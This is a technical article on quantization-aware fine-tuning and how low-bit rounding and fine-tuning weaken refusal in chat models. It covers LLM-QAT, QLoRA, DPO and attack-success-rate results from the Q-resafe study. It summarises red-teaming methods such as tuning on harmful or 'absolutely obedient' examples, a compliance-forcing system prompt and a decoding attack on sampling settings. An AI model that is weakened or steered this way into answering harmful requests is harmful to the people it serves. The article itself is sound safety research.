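# Quantization-aware fine-tuning with safety objectives for low-bit language models

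## Low-bit weights, simulated rounding and refusal training

A large language model's behaviour depends on several billion numbers called weights. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of permitted values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 and sometimes 3 or 2. For example, *LLM-QAT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023) lists LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, at 24.2 GB in its 16-bit form and 6.5 GB with 4-bit weights.

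Rounding also makes small changes throughout the model. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, by adjusting the same weights that quantization later rounds. A 4-bit copy of a model may therefore refuse less reliably than the original. Quantization-aware fine-tuning with safety objectives is further training that accounts for the rounding and aims to preserve or restore refusal.

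### Rounding four weights

The simplest kind of quantization uses an evenly spaced grid. A number called the scale, $s$, sets the spacing. Each weight $w$ becomes a small integer, its code, and the model multiplies the code by the scale to get a usable weight back:

$$\text{code} = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \times \text{code}.$$

Liu and colleagues use a common rule that sets the scale to $s = \max|w| / (2^{b-1}-1)$ for $b$ bits, so that the largest weight just fits. For the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.70 / 1 = 0.7 at 2 bits.

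| Original weight | 4-bit code | 4-bit value (scale 0.1) | 2-bit code | 2-bit value (scale 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding to 4 bits gives a rough copy of the weights, while rounding to 2 bits turns all but the largest to zero. The rounding error can reach half the scale, or 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits. Four bits allow 16 codes, but a grid symmetric around zero uses only 15 of them (−7 to 7). The same convention at 2 bits leaves three levels (−1, 0 and 1), which some papers call ternary, or 1.58-bit. In *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat 2-bit models as a different regime from 4-bit ones, with sharp losses across model families even after training. A method's success at 4 bits is therefore not evidence that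 it works at 2 bits.

The largest weight sets the scale for all the others, so an outlier makes their rounding coarser. If the 0.70 above were 2.8, the 4-bit scale would be 0.4, −0.33 would become −0.4, and the two small weights would both round to zero. Quantizers therefore divide the weights into blocks and give each block its own scale. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) uses blocks of 64 weights. Because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, its 4-bit format, NF4, spaces its 16 levels unevenly so that each should receive about the same number of weights. Newer graphics cards support 4-bit floating-point formats such as NVFP4 and MXFP4, which also use a scale per block.

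Engineers can also round a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. W4A4 introduces much more error because it rounds both factors in every multiplication to 4 bits.

### Rounding after training and rounding during it

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model's weights without retraining them. The better PTQ methods improve on rounding to the nearest level. GPTQ uses second-order information about the error to minimize the damage, and AWQ uses a small calibration set to find and protect the weight channels that matter most. PTQ takes little compute, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *QATFactory*, a training framework from Together AI, that it is still the usual practice in 2026. They say it works well at 8 bits, often does well enough at W4A16,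 and breaks down at W4A4.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) applies rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B in what they describe as the first application of QAT to large language models. At 16 bits, the model averaged 66.2 on eight common-sense tasks. When only the weights were rounded, to 4 bits, it averaged 63.0 with plain rounding and 64.4 with QAT. When they also rounded activations to 8 bits and the model's cache of earlier text to 4 bits, the best post-training quantization (PTQ) method scored 43.2 and QAT 60.7. On ordinary tasks, then, QAT has little lost accuracy to recover when only the weights are at 4 bits, but much more in harsher settings. None of these tasks contains a harmful request, so the scores don't measure refusal.

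During QAT, the trainer keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. At the start of each step, software rounds that copy to the low-bit grid and converts the result back to floating point. This is called simulated, or fake, quantization. With 4-bit weights, for example, the values lie on the 4-bit grid but the arithmetic runs in 16 bits, so the training hardware needn't support 4-bit arithmetic. The model then processes a batch of text with the rounded weights, and the trainer computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from what the trainer wants.

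So far the rounding causes no trouble. The difficulty is in the next move, where the trainer needs the gradient, meaning the direction in which to nudge each weight to lower the loss. Rounding is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so an honest calculation would tell the trainer that no small nudge makes any difference. The straight-through estimator (STE) gets round this by pretending that the staircase is a ramp. It treats rounding as the identity function, and passes the gradient at the rounded weight unchanged to the stored one:

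$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}.$$

If the quantizer clips large weights to the ends of its grid, the STE sets the gradient to zero for any weight beyond them. The trainer then updates the stored weight. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $\eta$, the whole step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(Q(w_t)),$$

where $Q$ stands for rounding to the grid and back.

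With a scale of 0.1, the weight 0.12 from the table is rounded to 0.1 in the forward pass, but the trainer also stores the unrounded value. If each gradient step raises the stored weight by 0.01, it goes to 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, and the rounded value jumps from 0.1 to 0.2 around the third or fourth step. Without the stored copy, the weight would stay at 0.1, because 0.1 plus 0.01 rounds back to 0.1 every time. As Song and colleagues put it, the high-precision copy preserves small updates that rounding would otherwise wipe out. It is also the main reason QAT uses so much memory, since the trainer has to hold that copy and the optimizer's records for every weight, and often a second, unrounded model for the quantized one to imitate.

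The STE is a crude approximation, and its errors become noticeable at low bit-widths. A weight close to the midpoint between two levels can flip back and forth between them during training. A smaller learning rate makes the flips rarer but not smaller, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Beyond Shadow Weights* on this point. They also found that in a 2-bit run on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the loss of the stored high-precision weights rose substantially while the loss of the rounded weights stayed much lower. The stored weights are a by-product of QAT, so checking whether it has restored refusal requires testing the rounded model.

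The trainer can choose what the loss measures in this procedure. Liu and colleagues used distillation, which trains the rounded model to match the full-precision model's probabilities for each next word. A trainer could instead use a loss that rewards refusals.

### Adapters on frozen 4-bit weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes $XW + XAB$ (usually with a constant factor on the second term). If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000. QLoRA applies this to a model whose frozen weights are stored in NF4, a 4-bit format. The software converts these weights to 16 bits each time a layer needs them, and gradients flow through them to the 16-bit adapter, the only part that changes. Dettmers and colleagues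 report that this cut the memory for fine-tuning a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU.

Papers disagree on whether QLoRA is quantization-aware training (QAT). *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of the main works on refusal in quantized models, lists it as QAT with LoRA fine-tuning. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) puts it among the methods based on post-training quantization (PTQ), because the model is quantized before it is fine-tuned. *LoTA-QAF* (2025) uses its own term for the family, "quantization-aware fine-tuning", and treats QLoRA as the family's pivotal work. *LoftQ* (2023) reserves the term QAT for quantizing and fine-tuning the full model at the same time.

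QAT normally computes the loss through rounded weights and also trains the weights it rounds. QLoRA does only the first, which is the source of the disagreement. Every forward pass runs through the 4-bit base, so the adapter can learn to compensate for the rounding error. But the base weights stay fixed and the adapter isn't rounded, so training needs no straight-through estimator. The narrower usage, which excludes QLoRA, seems more useful because it separates two procedures with very different resource requirements and draws attention to a practical problem with merging. Because the adapter was never rounded during training, merging it into the 4-bit weights can erase part of what it learned. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured this effect for small updates. The distinction also matters when reading Chen and colleagues, whose statements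 about "QAT methods" cover both LLM-QAT, which trains the weights it rounds, and QLoRA, which doesn't.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers train refusal with two kinds of data. The first is supervised examples, which pair a harmful request with a written refusal. Training raises the probability of each word in the refusal, as with any other text the model should imitate. A good set also includes harmless requests with proper answers, since a model trained only on refusals may start refusing everything.

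The second kind is preference pairs. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one of which the trainer prefers. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer refuses and the other complies. The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trainer first fits a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version.

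Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (w for winner) and $y_l$ is the other (l for loser). $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the starting point. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive when $y$ is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference, and negative when it is less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any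 number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula from the older method in a few lines. The older method maximizes the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference. The best possible model under this objective, $\pi^*(y|x)$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the standard model of preferences, $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss.

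Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss would also fall if both answers became less likely but the harmful one's probability fell by a larger factor. A low DPO loss therefore shows only that the refusal has become more likely relative to one particular alternative, which doesn't prove that the model now refuses.

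The loss holds the model close to a reference. When the model is quantized, a trainer could use either the full-precision model or the quantized one as that reference.

### What the tests count

The usual measure of refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. The name comes from work on adversarial attacks, but researchers also use it for plain harmful requests. The most common source of prompts is AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 0.3% for the full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct, two chat models with extensive alignment training.

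Those figures depend on the test set-up. When Chen and colleagues changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, the attack success rate (ASR) for the same full-precision Llama model ranged from 18.2% to 29.8%. ASRs are therefore mainly useful for comparing results from the same set-up.

Helpfulness is the quality of answers to harmless requests. In MT-Bench, the model answers multi-turn questions in eight categories, and a stronger language model, usually GPT-4, grades the replies out of 10. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, but reports how often the judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. The full-precision Llama model above scores 6.65 on MT-Bench and 71.37% on AlpacaEval. Many quantization papers instead report multiple-choice accuracy, which can miss a loss in answer quality. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving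 Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, describe a model quantized with AWQ that kept accuracy comparable to the original's on common-sense questions, although GPT-4 rated only 35% of its sentences as good as the original's.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and it must be measured to interpret the other metrics. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. It would score badly on MT-Bench, but most MT-Bench questions don't involve sensitive subjects, so a model could score well there and still refuse a nurse who asks about a lethal dose. The usual tests for over-refusal are XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist largely of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

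### Where a safety objective can enter

A refusal loss, whether supervised or DPO, needs something to adjust, and a low-bit model offers three candidates.

The trainer can update all the weights through simulated rounding, as in ordinary QAT. This allows the most freedom, because any weight can move to a different level on the grid, but it also takes the most memory.

The trainer can instead freeze the base model and train only adapters. QLoRA does just this, while some hybrids also round the sum of base and adapter at every training step, so that the adapter goes through the rounding too. It is unclear how much refusal training loses by updating so few parameters. The QATFactory experiments provide some evidence for general ability. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-bit Qwen3.5-9B by distillation and found that rank-16 adapters used 2.9 times less memory than full training but produced a worse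 model, and that a higher rank didn't close the gap.

The last candidate is the quantizer itself. Gradient descent can learn its scales and its zero points, the offsets that some quantizers use to shift the grid. *SiLQ* (2025) learns them alongside the weights, and EfficientQAT, a two-stage method, updates nothing else in its second stage. PEQA, which *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) describes as a forerunner, freezes every code and learns one scale per output channel. This takes very few resources, and the result is still an ordinary low-bit model with nothing to merge. The four weights from the table show the limits. With the 4-bit codes fixed at 7, −3, 1 and 0, raising the scale from 0.1 to 0.11 gives 0.77, −0.33, 0.11 and 0. The second weight is now exactly right, but the first is further off because they share a scale. The fourth stays at zero whatever the scale.

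## How much refusal is lost without a safety objective

Common quantization methods are designed to preserve general quality. The usual training losses don't reward refusal, so any refusal that survives is a by-product. Before proposing a remedy, Chen and colleagues measured how much survives. They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct to 8 and 4 bits using four methods, then counted how many harmful requests the resulting models answered.

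Chen and colleagues' best-known figures are for Llama at 4 bits. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.3% to 16.9% after LLM-QAT on harmless data, and to 42.3% after QLoRA on the same data. These increases mix the effects of storing weights in 4 bits and fine-tuning, since both methods also fine-tune the model. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that even slight fine-tuning can weaken refusal in a well-aligned full-precision model. Readers can only partly separate the two effects using the paper's tables.

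### Four methods and three kinds of tuning data

The four methods differ in how much training they involve. AWQ only rounds the weights. AQLM, another post-training method, represents small groups of weights as sums of entries from learned tables and then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT trains all the weights through simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains adapters on a frozen low-bit base.

Apart from AWQ, each method needs text to train on, and Chen and colleagues tried three kinds:

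- harmless conversations from UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary chat dialogues;
- 10 harmful instructions from AdvBench paired with harmful answers, with further runs on 50 and 100 such examples;
- 10 examples with nothing toxic in them, which teach the model to play an "absolutely obedient" assistant.

People would rarely quantize a model on harmful data by accident, so the harmful-data runs are more like a stress test, or a simulation of what happens when someone tampers with the training set.

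The results also depend on the test prompts. For models tuned on harmless or directly harmful text, the testers put a system prompt before each request, telling the model to "always execute users' instructions". This encourages compliance, so the ASRs are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. The paper's appendix also describes testing untuned models with system prompts meant to produce safe answers. It is unclear from the paper whether the 0.3% starting figure comes from such a test. If it does, part of the rise to 16.9% comes from the change of prompt.

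For models tuned on the obedience examples, the testers used a different prompt, which repeated the demand for absolute obedience. The test therefore gave the model the same role it had learned in training. Chen and colleagues conclude that indirectly harmful data do more damage than directly harmful data, but their results can't support that comparison because the prompts and the number of training passes differed.

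The table gives the ASRs for the 4-bit models and for the 16-bit models that Chen and colleagues tuned on harmful data. The runs on directly harmful data lasted five epochs (passes over the data), and the obedience runs lasted ten.

| Model and method | Harmless data | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples | 10 obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 16-bit | not reported | 50.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
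| Llama, AQLM | 18.5% | 77.4% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 71.2% | 93.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama, QLoRA | 42.3% | 85.3% | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | not reported | 42.3% | 70.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 52.9% | 75.9% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4% | 61.3% | 70.9% | 68.6% |

These numbers come from the paper's tables, which differ slightly for QLoRA on harmless data. One table has 42.3% for Llama and 39.4% for Gemma, and another has 42.5% and 39.1%. The paper's text sometimes differs more from the tables. For example, it gives 83.7% for Llama after LLM-QAT on directly harmful data, while the tables have 71.2% for 10 examples and 93.8% for 100.

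With harmless data, QLoRA loses the most refusal of the four methods on both models, and it gains no helpfulness in return. At 4 bits, it has the lowest AlpacaEval score of the four on both models, with 63.92% for Llama (71.37% for the original) and 59.13% for Gemma (66.53% for the original). On MT-Bench, it ties with AQLM for last place on Llama. Chen and colleagues suggest that QLoRA sacrifices safety for usefulness and efficiency, but these scores don't support the part about usefulness.

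LLM-QAT is the more worrying case for anyone who checks only general quality, because MT-Bench would not have revealed the safety problem. The 4-bit Llama it produced answered 16.9% of harmful requests but scored 6.71 on MT-Bench, slightly above the original's 6.65.

### AWQ and the decoding attack

AWQ should be the clearest test of how rounding alone affects refusal, because it involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama, and in one comparison they give 0.3% for the full-precision model.

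The two figures come from different tests. Chen and colleagues measured the 42.4% under a decoding attack, in which the attacker changes the settings that control how the model picks words but doesn't change the prompt. These settings include temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely words, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Full-precision Llama also answers many harmful requests under this attack.

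| Llama under the decoding attack | 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

The 42.4% was measured at a top-p of 0.7, where the 16-bit model scores 25.1%. The rise at that setting is therefore 17.3 percentage points, not 42.1, and it is the largest rise among the six settings. Averaged over all six, the 16-bit model scores 24.6% and the 4-bit model 36.4%, a rise of about 12 points. For Gemma, the averages are 9.7% and 15.9%.

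Chen and colleagues also checked whether their text-matching scoring rule had inflated the results. They rescored the same answers with the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to decide whether a response is harmful, and got 41.5%, compared with 42.4% from text matching. This makes a scoring error unlikely, but it does not correct for the mismatched starting point.

A separate comparison in the paper gives 17.4% for the 4-bit AWQ Llama and 10.5% for the 8-bit version. Chen and colleagues don't state the test prompt there, but the AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA figures in the same comparison match those from the ordinary test, so the AWQ figures probably come from that test too. If they do, 17.4% is the better estimate of what 4-bit rounding alone does to this model. The rise from 0.3% is still a serious loss of refusal, but 17.4% is less than half the figure the paper puts forward.

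### Separating tuning from rounding

To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs four versions of the model: untuned and tuned at 16 bits, and untuned and tuned at 4 bits, all tested in the same way. The total rise in ASR then splits into two parts:

$$\text{ASR}_{4,\text{tuned}} - \text{ASR}_{16,\text{untuned}} = (\text{ASR}_{16,\text{tuned}} - \text{ASR}_{16,\text{untuned}}) + (\text{ASR}_{4,\text{tuned}} - \text{ASR}_{16,\text{tuned}}).$$

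The first bracket is what the tuning data do to a full-precision model. The second is whatever the low-bit procedure adds.

Chen and colleagues provide a 16-bit control for tuning on harmful data. After tuning on 10 harmful examples, the 16-bit Llama reaches 50.0% and the QLoRA version reaches 85.3%. Of the 85-point rise, 49.7 points would have occurred without quantization, and QLoRA adds the other 35.3. LLM-QAT adds 21.2 points. QLoRA's share of the rise is smaller on Gemma, at 19 of 52.1 points.

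With 100 harmful examples, the differences shrink because the data already destroy most of a model's refusal, leaving little for rounding to remove. The 16-bit Llama answers 80.3% of the requests and the AQLM version 81.9%. Gemma answers 70.0% at 16 bits, 70.9% with QLoRA and 66.0% with AQLM. The larger remaining gaps are on Llama, where QLoRA scores 15.4 points above the 16-bit model and LLM-QAT 13.5. On Gemma, LLM-QAT scores 5.9 points above the 16-bit model.

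The 8-bit results count against rounding error as the cause of the second bracket, QLoRA's extra 35.3 points. On a simple symmetric grid, 8-bit levels lie about 18 times closer together than 4-bit levels, because the step size is the largest weight divided by 127 instead of 7. If rounding error caused the extra points, most of them should vanish at 8 bits. But Llama tuned with 8-bit QLoRA on the 10 harmful examples has an ASR of 83.2%, only 2.1 points below the 4-bit version.

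The results for the other methods are similar. With 10 harmful examples, going from 8 bits to 4 raises the ASR by 1.6 to 5.8 points across the two models and three methods. The gap between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions is much larger, at 7.8 to 33.2 points. With harmless data, going from 8 bits to 4 raises the ASR by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

This has two possible explanations. Refusal might be so fragile that even the small errors from 8-bit rounding disrupt it, so that coarser rounding does little further damage. Or the low-bit runs might differ from the 16-bit runs in something other than rounding, such as the learning rate, the number of trained parameters or the loss. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the paper doesn't say whether the 16-bit runs used the same training settings. It also seems more likely for QLoRA, because an 8-bit base model is normally very close to the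 original and 33 points is a lot to attribute to so small a change.

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) takes the opposite side.

According to that paper, quantized models lose substantially more of their safety training during fine-tuning than full-precision models do because of quantization error. In this explanation, rounding first shifts the model away from its safe behaviour, and the error then distorts the path of fine-tuning. The higher ASRs of the low-bit models tuned on 10 harmful examples fit this explanation. The nearly equal results at 8 and 4 bits fit it less well, since the smaller error at 8 bits should produce a smaller shift and less distortion.

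For harmless data, the case most developers care about, the rise in ASR can't be divided between tuning and the low-bit procedure, because Chen and colleagues give no ASR for a 16-bit model tuned on UltraChat. If such a model scored 15%, LLM-QAT's 16.9% would be almost entirely an effect of tuning. If it scored 1%, nearly all of the rise would come from the low-bit procedure.

Knowing the amount of harmless data would help narrow this down, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text describes 10 randomly chosen samples from UltraChat. The appendix describes one epoch on UltraChat, and for a later experiment the paper names a version called Ultrachat_200k. One pass over 10 conversations would hardly change a model, but one pass over some 200,000 might change it a lot.

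Without fine-tuning, 4-bit AWQ gives 17.4% on what is probably the same test, compared with 16.9% for LLM-QAT and 18.5% for AQLM. If each figure is based on all 520 AdvBench instructions, each has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the differences could be due to chance. This rough comparison suggests that LLM-QAT on harmless data preserves about as much refusal as quantizing without fine-tuning.

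Chen and colleagues also tested NF4, QLoRA's 4-bit format, and found an attack success rate (ASR) of 23.9% before any repair. They don't say which model or prompt they used. If it was Llama under the ordinary prompt, training the adapter on harmless conversations raised the ASR by about 18 points on top of the increase from quantization. The adapter's training data, which contain few or no refusals, would then matter nearly as much as the 4-bit weights.

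### Whether quantization-aware training is safer

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization-aware training (QAT), in which they include QLoRA, generally preserves more safety than post-training quantization (PTQ) as long as the tuning data are harmless. They attribute this to QAT adjusting the weights during quantization, which compensates for lost information.

In 2025, another group of researchers reached the opposite conclusion from a much wider comparison. They made 66 quantized variants of four language models, using four PTQ methods and two forms of QAT (QLoRA and training with the straight-through estimator, or STE), and tested them on four safety benchmarks. Both PTQ and QAT could weaken refusal, but the QAT variants tended to be less safe, and some did worse than "uncensored" models, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

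The wider study also included 1,067 difficult questions selected by people, with human safety judgments on 4,268 answers. That is enough to judge one answer per question from only four of the 66 variants.

Much of the disagreement disappears in the detailed figures from Chen and colleagues. For Llama at 4 bits, the two QAT methods average 29.6% (16.9% and 42.3%). The two PTQ methods average 30.5%, slightly worse, but only if AWQ's figure is the 42.4% from the decoding attack. With AWQ's 17.4% instead, the PTQ average falls to 18.0%, well below that of QAT. For Gemma, PTQ does better even with AWQ under attack, averaging 21.6% against 30.1% for QAT. LLM-QAT is the only QAT method that does well in their results, and its 1.6-point lead over AQLM on Llama is within the margin of chance. Both groups find QLoRA unsafe. The wider study also counts AWQ among the better methods at 4 bits, which is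 more consistent with 17.4% than with 42.4%.

The remaining difference is that LLM-QAT did fairly well in one study, while training with the STE did badly in the other. LLM-QAT also uses the STE, so the way the gradient passes through the rounding can't by itself explain the difference, but the loss might. The original LLM-QAT distills from the full-precision model, on text generated by that model, so the quantized model learns from a teacher that still refuses. A model trained to reproduce an ordinary instruction dataset learns only from that data, which usually contains few refusals. Chen and colleagues replaced the generated text with their own three datasets and don't say whether they kept the distillation loss, so this explanation remains a guess.

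Chen and colleagues' ranking could also easily change with a third model or a different set of prompts. They used two models from the same size class and drew their harmful requests from AdvBench, whose instructions are obviously harmful. A quantized model might still refuse those and fail on subtler ones. The wider study found that no method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, bit-widths and models.

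## Training all the weights through simulated rounding

After LLM-QAT training on harmless data, the 4-bit Llama answered 16.9% of harmful requests. The most direct remedy is to keep the same procedure but change the loss, so that training teaches the rounded model to refuse such requests while adapting its weights to rounding.

### A loss with two terms

The combined loss is

$$L(w) = L_{\text{task}}(Q(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(Q(w)).$$

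As before, $w$ stands for the stored high-precision weights and $Q$ for rounding to the grid and back. The task term is usually distillation from the full-precision model on ordinary text. In its simplest form, the safety term is $-\log \pi_{Q(w)}(y|x)$, averaged over harmful requests $x$ with written refusals $y$. A trainer could use the DPO loss instead. The coefficient $\lambda$ scales the safety term.

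Both terms use the rounded weights because users will run those. The straight-through estimator (STE) then passes both gradients to the stored weight, with the safety gradient multiplied by $\lambda$.

Task and safety gradients can push a stored weight back and forth across a rounding boundary. The weight in the earlier example starts at 0.12 and rounds to 0.1 below 0.15 and to 0.2 above it. Suppose ordinary answers are best when this weight is 0.12 and refusals are best when it is 0.20, and each loss term is half the squared distance between the rounded weight and its best value. While the weight rounds to 0.1, the task gradient is −0.02 and the safety gradient is −0.10, so both raise the stored value. Once the stored value passes 0.15, the safety gradient is zero and the task gradient is +0.08, which lowers the stored value again.

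The weight therefore keeps hopping across the boundary. If $p$ is the share of steps it spends at 0.2, the upward and downward pushes balance when

$$(1-p)(0.02 + 0.10\lambda) = 0.08\,p.$$

$p$ is 20% with no safety term, 60% at $\lambda = 1$ and 80% at $\lambda = 3$. The finished model uses only one of the two levels, depending on which side of the boundary the weight is on when training stops. A larger $\lambda$ leaves more such weights on the side that favours refusal. In a short run, the safety term mostly changes weights that start near a boundary, since the others don't have time to reach one.

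The example also shows why refusal can reduce helpfulness more on a coarse grid. At 16 bits and $\lambda = 1$, the weight could settle at 0.16, with a task loss of 0.0008. At 4 bits, the nearest available values are 0.1, with a task loss of 0.0002, and 0.2, with a task loss of 0.0032. Real models have billions of weights that can partly offset each other's errors, so the loss of helpfulness should be smaller in practice.

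When training converges, the two gradients cancel, so $\nabla L_{\text{task}} = -\lambda \nabla L_{\text{safe}}$. $\lambda$ therefore sets how much ordinary answer quality the trainer will give up for a small gain in refusal. The same weights handle harmful and harmless requests, so a large $\lambda$ can also cause over-refusal. The supervised term weakens as the model learns, because its gradient for each word of the refusal is proportional to one minus that word's probability. At a probability of 99%, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was at 50%. After that, $\lambda$ matters mainly for harmful requests that the model still answers.

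### LLM-QAT and its self-generated text

LLM-QAT is the natural place to add such a term. Liu and colleagues designed it for developers who have a model but not its training data, so the model writes its own training text. The procedure has three steps:

1. The full-precision model receives a random first token (a word or piece of a word) and continues from there. It picks the likeliest token for the first three to five tokens, then samples the rest according to their probabilities. Always picking the likeliest one would produce repetitive text. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 such texts.
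2. The trainer feeds each text to the full-precision model, the teacher, and to the rounded model, the student. The loss is the cross-entropy between their next-token probabilities, and each step updates all the stored weights through the STE.
3. At the end, the trainer rounds the stored weights one last time and discards the high-precision copy.

This text probably contains few refusals. A chat model refuses in response to harmful requests, and text generated from a random token will rarely open with one. Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour only in the situations that the text contains, so the student gets little training on whether to refuse or answer. This problem did not arise for Liu and colleagues because their teachers were the original LLaMA models, which Meta released without chat or refusal training.

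If the teacher is a chat model, a trainer could add harmful requests to the text and have the teacher reply. The student would then train on the teacher's refusals and its probabilities for every word, so the distillation term would help teach the student to refuse, as the safety term does. The student would also copy the teacher's mistakes, including any harmful answers.

### Memory for 7 billion weights

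Full quantization-aware training (QAT) needs far more memory than the finished model. Most trainers use the optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

| What the trainer stores | Bytes per weight | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| High-precision copy, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
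| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The 4-bit weights take half a byte each, or 3.5 GB in total, so training needs 32 times as much memory, or 112 GB, before counting activations. A 16-bit teacher adds 14 GB, bringing the total to 126 GB. A DPO safety term also needs a reference model, but the teacher can serve as one without using more memory.

In *Beyond 4 Bits*, a study of 2-bit models, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) count 14 bytes of memory per weight, including the teacher. The 32-bit copy is optional and adds 4 bytes. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8.03 billion weights, the 14 bytes per weight come to 112.4 GB, which they estimate takes two 80 GB data-centre GPUs.

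*ECO* (2026) describes a way to train without the high-precision copy, which would save 28 GB of the memory in the table above. Its experiments include 4-bit QAT of DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Deleting the copy without any other change made training diverge, and so did deleting it and rounding up or down at random. ECO matched the training loss of ordinary QAT and came close to its accuracy on standard benchmarks.

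### Developers who post-train at 4 bits

Large developers have enough memory for this method, and since 2025 several have used weights rounded to 4 bits during post-training. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it includes teaching the model to refuse some requests. If this refusal training uses the rounded weights, it is QAT with a safety objective, even if the developer doesn't call it that.

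These are mostly mixture-of-experts models, which split much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so developers round the experts' weights and usually leave much of the rest at higher precision.

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that OpenAI post-trained with expert weights in MXFP4. This format stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. During post-training, OpenAI taught the models to refuse using deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The card doesn't specify whether this safety training ran on the rounded weights.

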